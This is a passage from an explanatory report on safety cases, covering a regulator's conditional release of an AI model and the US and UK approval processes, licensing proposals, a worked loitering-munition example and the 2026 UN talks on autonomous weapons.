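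In September the regulator consents to the model's release through the company's own service, where the company can block requests and close accounts. The consent does not cover publishing the weights. Under its conditions, the company must repair any broken safeguard within a set time, limit how long the model works without human approval, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The regulator publishes the safety case after removing details that would help an attacker.

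By December the company has a list of changes it wants to make, and spending three months on each would make no sense. It can change the website's colours without telling anyone. It must install an urgent safeguard repair at once and report it afterwards, because waiting for consent would leave people exposed. If it has retrained the model to write better code, it must first check which claims depended on the old hacking scores, repeat those tests and send in the results. If it wants the model to work alone for a week instead of an hour, it needs new consent, because the safety case didn't cover that use.

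Small changes can also add up, so the company has to compare every new version with the one in the accepted safety case, not with the previous version.

If the regulator later suspends the model, hospitals and companies could lose a service they rely on. The developer should keep the last accepted version ready to run, and should show before release that it can switch customers back to it within hours. If that version has the same fault, customers will need a way to work without the model, and the developer will have to tell them this when they sign up.

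## Safety cases for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. A person still decides to launch it, but its software picks the vehicle, building or person it will hit. There is no agreed international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Just Security, an online law journal, complains that people routinely confuse weapons that act alone with weapons that an operator supervises.

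People disagree about whether autonomous weapons are safe for their own side and for bystanders, whether using them is lawful, and whether they should exist. A safety case can settle only the dispute about safety. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Engineers can use tests and analysis to estimate how often a weapon makes such mistakes, and in what conditions.

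A safety case can supply evidence about whether using a weapon would be lawful, but it can't settle the question. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. It also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Tests may show how often a weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, but not whether destroying a particular bridge is worth the lives of the people likely to be on it. The moral objection that no machine should decide to kill a person would also apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

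### Who approves a new weapon

In Britain, Defence Standard 00-56 sets safety requirements for the defence ministry's contractors, and ASEMS guides the ministry's own project teams. Under ASEMS, a safety case should at least provide evidence that the safety requirements are the right ones, that the system meets them, that key staff were competent and that the project complied with the law. Some equipment also needs approval from regulators inside the ministry, such as the naval authorities responsible for key hazards.

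A project may pass a milestone with gaps in its safety case if it accepts limits on how people use the equipment. The official in charge should then consider how to tell users about those limits, how to enforce them, and whether several limits could combine to make the equipment less safe. ASEMS warns officials not to rush this assessment to meet a deadline.

The UK Ministry of Defence added rules for AI in November 2024 with JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The rules apply to all the ministry's AI, including weapons, and put senior officers in each part of the ministry in charge of using AI responsibly. Teams have to assess ethical risks as well as safety, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

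Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In Britain, military lawyers carry out these reviews. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews. A weapon that passes can still be used unlawfully, so commanders must also judge whether each attack is lawful.

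Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every strike. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the Pentagon's policy. The 2023 revision still does not ban any particular weapon, but according to Breaking Defense (2023) it added a page-long flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee the process.

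Under a US Department of Defense directive, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the department can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". It also cites a spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The review may have discouraged companies from proposing such weapons, or the exemptions may have let the weapons avoid it.

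President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The Pentagon was still working on the update in late September, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, and does not appear to have announced a new version since. The table therefore describes the 2023 text.

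| Practice | Who judges | On what evidence | Independent of the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British safety case | The project team, and internal regulators for some equipment | Hazard analysis, tests, records of competence and compliance | Regulators are outside the project but inside the ministry |
| JSP 936 | Senior officers and officials responsible for AI | Assessments of ethical and safety risks, test results | No, they belong to the ministry that will use the AI |
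| Article 36 review in Britain | Military lawyers | The weapon's design, intended use and test results | Outside the project but inside the ministry |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior Pentagon officials and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Tests under realistic conditions, a legal review, plans for human judgement | Outside the programme but inside the department |

All these people work for the organisation that wants the weapon. They may be expert and conscientious, but none can withhold consent from outside, as ONR can at a nuclear site. The Nimrod's safety case failed under a similar arrangement.

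Outsiders sometimes review military AI projects. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six projects had identified risks in using them in the field. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, and a safety case for an AI weapon depends on such monitoring. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

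The Pentagon has moved the burden of proof for counter-drone systems towards officials who would refuse them, and they now have more to explain than officials who approve. The St. Kitts and Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces a policy under which officials must treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for any refusal. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information. The services are also not to repeat a safety review of the same system in the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, which is sensible. The policy does not authorise any breach of law or safety.

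### Licensing a lethal robot

In *Developing Danger*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith proposed a licensing process open to public comment. The developer of a dangerous new technology would define a reasonable level of risk and present a public safety case, covering design, testing and later monitoring, to demonstrate that its product achieved that level. The regulator and anyone else interested would comment, and the developer would have to answer in public. If the regulator found the case reasonable, the developer would certify that the product matched it and could then start selling.

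Smith first sketched this process for automated road vehicles. He mentions lethal robots only as one of several technologies that early policy proposals suggested licensing. But he thinks licensing is most justified when a failure could endanger people who don't use the product, and when the harm would be substantial, irreversible and impossible to compensate. Both conditions apply to an autonomous weapon that could kill a civilian by mistake.

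Safety-case licensing would need changes for autonomous weapons. The customer is a government, so a regulator that reports to the defence minister would be judging its own government's purchase. The developer also shouldn't define reasonable risk when the people at risk live in another country and can't comment. A legislature could define it instead and appoint security-cleared reviewers from outside the defence ministry. The reviewers could publish the weapon's main safety claims and the limits on its use, but keep the technical evidence secret.

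A licence would also have to cover the right parts of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software which combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs drones is itself becoming a weapon, and that the American definition should include it. This matters for safety cases because a munition may hit its assigned target accurately after other software has wrongly marked a school as a barracks. ASEMS partly addresses this by requiring whoever is responsible for the larger system to check that each component is safe enough to use in it.

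### A munition that chooses its own target

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles an area until it finds a target, and then dives into the target. Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar transmitters, has worked this way since the 1990s. Armies want more capable versions because most drones need a constant link to an operator, which jamming can cut. CSIS reports that a strike by one small drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people. CSIS is inconsistent about whether Russia has fielded fully autonomous drones, but says target-recognition software is already routine in Ukraine.

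Suppose a company offers a munition that uses a camera to find mobile missile launchers. This example and its figures are invented. The top claim might be:

*When a trained crew sends it into an approved area for no more than one hour, the munition attacks only enemy missile launchers, and the risk to friendly forces and civilians is as low as reasonably practicable.*

Some of the sub-claims are ordinary engineering. The munition must not explode in storage or during launch, it must stay inside the area, and its warhead must become harmless if it finds no target. Weapons engineers have long tested fuzes and batteries, and a reviewer could judge the test results much as they would for any other missile.

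The sub-claim about attacking only launchers is much harder to support. In most safety cases any death counts as a failure, but this weapon is meant to kill the launcher's crew, so its safety case has to separate intended harm from unintended harm. That distinction is partly legal, because the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A camera system that recognises launchers may not recognise a surrender. It may also fail to distinguish friendly launchers from enemy ones if both armies use the same type, as Russia and Ukraine have done with Soviet designs.

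The enemy can also make the weapon more dangerous to civilians without affecting its accuracy. Suppose the software recognises 95% of launchers and mistakes one civilian lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. If the munition searches an area with 10 launchers and 2,000 lorries, it will on average pick out 9.5 launchers and two lorries, so about 17% of its possible targets are civilian. If the enemy then hides nine of the launchers, it will on average pick out 0.95 launchers and still two lorries, so about 68% of its possible targets are civilian, even though the software is as accurate as it was in the tests.

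A stricter setting would reduce the civilian share of those hit. If the software mistakes only one lorry in 10,000 for a launcher but recognises only 60% of launchers, the civilian share falls to about 3% with ten launchers present and 25% with one. But the software then misses four launchers in ten instead of one in twenty, and those it misses may shoot down friendly aircraft. Under ALARP, the operator may refuse the stricter setting only if this sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the civilian lives saved. That means weighing the lives of a country's own pilots against those of foreign civilians, and no court or regulator has decided how much weight each should get. The bands of tolerable risk don't help much either, because one society gets the benefit and another bears much of the risk.

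Field data would show how accurate the estimates are, but this weapon destroys its camera and memory when it succeeds. The wreckage is usually in enemy territory, where investigators can't inspect it. The munition could transmit a picture before it hits, but only if the link works, and the military wanted autonomy because links fail. Trials on a range are safer and better recorded, but even 3,000 without an error would only rule out an error rate above about 1 in 1,000, and only for the vehicles and disguises the testers thought of. Designs also change quickly in war. CSIS counts around 400 types of drone in Ukrainian service, too many for a small team of reviewers to examine in detail after every change.

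Much of the evidence would be secret, because an enemy could learn from a full list of defeaters which paint, netting or decoy fools the camera. Steinzor's objection to confidential offshore safety cases applies here too. The few reviewers with security clearance are also likely to share training and assumptions with the people who wrote the case.

The most effective fix is to narrow the context. In a desert area with 20 lorries instead of 2,000, the original software would pick out an average of 0.02 lorries, or about 0.2% of its possible targets. Even if the enemy hid nine launchers, the share would be about 2%. A regulator could reasonably accept a case for that area and reject one for a city, even if the munition and test results were the same.

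Somebody then has to enforce the limit, and a crew under attack may be tempted to ignore it. The designers could store the approved area in the munition so that it can't attack elsewhere. But if the enemy jams satellite navigation, the munition may be unable to determine its position. It could abort whenever its position was uncertain, which would protect civilians but give the enemy an easy way to protect its launchers. A safety case would at least require a senior official to consider that choice before a war, instead of leaving it to a programmer.

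The military must also be able to withdraw the munition if it finds a fault later. Trump's memorandum says no company should be able to disable or modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That prevents a supplier from switching off a weapon during a battle, but it means the armed forces need their own staff to notice dangerous faults and the authority to act on them.

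### Bans, safeguards and national reviews

Campaigners for a ban do not accept that better evidence would solve the problem. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called algorithmic targeting a moral boundary that should not be crossed. It may also be hard to hold anyone to account if the munition hits a lorry while performing within its accepted error rate, because the developer has met the specification and the commander has obeyed the limits. A safety case could name the person who accepted the error rate, but that person did not choose to attack that lorry, so opponents can fairly say that a human decision is still missing.

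The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants a narrower ban. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. The desert munition targets vehicles, so it might be allowed if its maker could show that it was predictable. A safety case would be a natural way to do that. Either ban would be difficult to verify, because a software update may be enough to make a drone that asks an operator for approval attack on its own.

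Others want armed forces to develop the weapons but test and govern them properly. CSIS says "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because rivals learn from each use in combat. It recommends starting in training exercises and assessing performance and risk as the military gives the systems more autonomy. Its main concern is military advantage, but a regulator could use the same stages as hold points. Exercises produce better records than combat, though the opposing side in an exercise has less reason to invent new tactics than an enemy fighting for survival. Congress may set some requirements of its own. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in July.

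The United States and Russia have argued in UN talks that the existing law of war, applied by each state, already covers autonomous weapons. This argument has some merit, because commanders don't want weapons that kill their own troops or miss their targets, and a national review can use secret evidence that no international inspector would see. But that self-interest protects a country's own soldiers much better than it protects foreign civilians, and a government can loosen its own rules quietly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes American targeting doctrine that officials revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

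The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In early September 2026, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours getting changes to a draft text. Fakti.bg, relaying the Washington Post, reports that the draft no longer includes the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, or a provision for a person to check certain targets before a strike. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, citing Human Rights Watch, reports that references to explaining and tracing how the weapons work were also removed. The draft still recognises that complying with the law of war requires human control and judgement, and still restricts weapons that can't be used lawfully.

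Those deletions matter for safety cases because, if a treaty required predictability and reliability, each state would need some reasoned way to show them, and other states could ask to see at least a summary. Without those words, a state could satisfy the text with a legal opinion. Trump's memorandum requires the American military's AI to be reliable and controllable, so the United States accepts part of the standard at home while resisting it as an international obligation.

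In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. Fewer, about 100, supported binding rules at the convention's review conference in November, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting treaty negotiations, but the proposal failed. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

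The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Any of the 128 states can still block a binding text in 2028.
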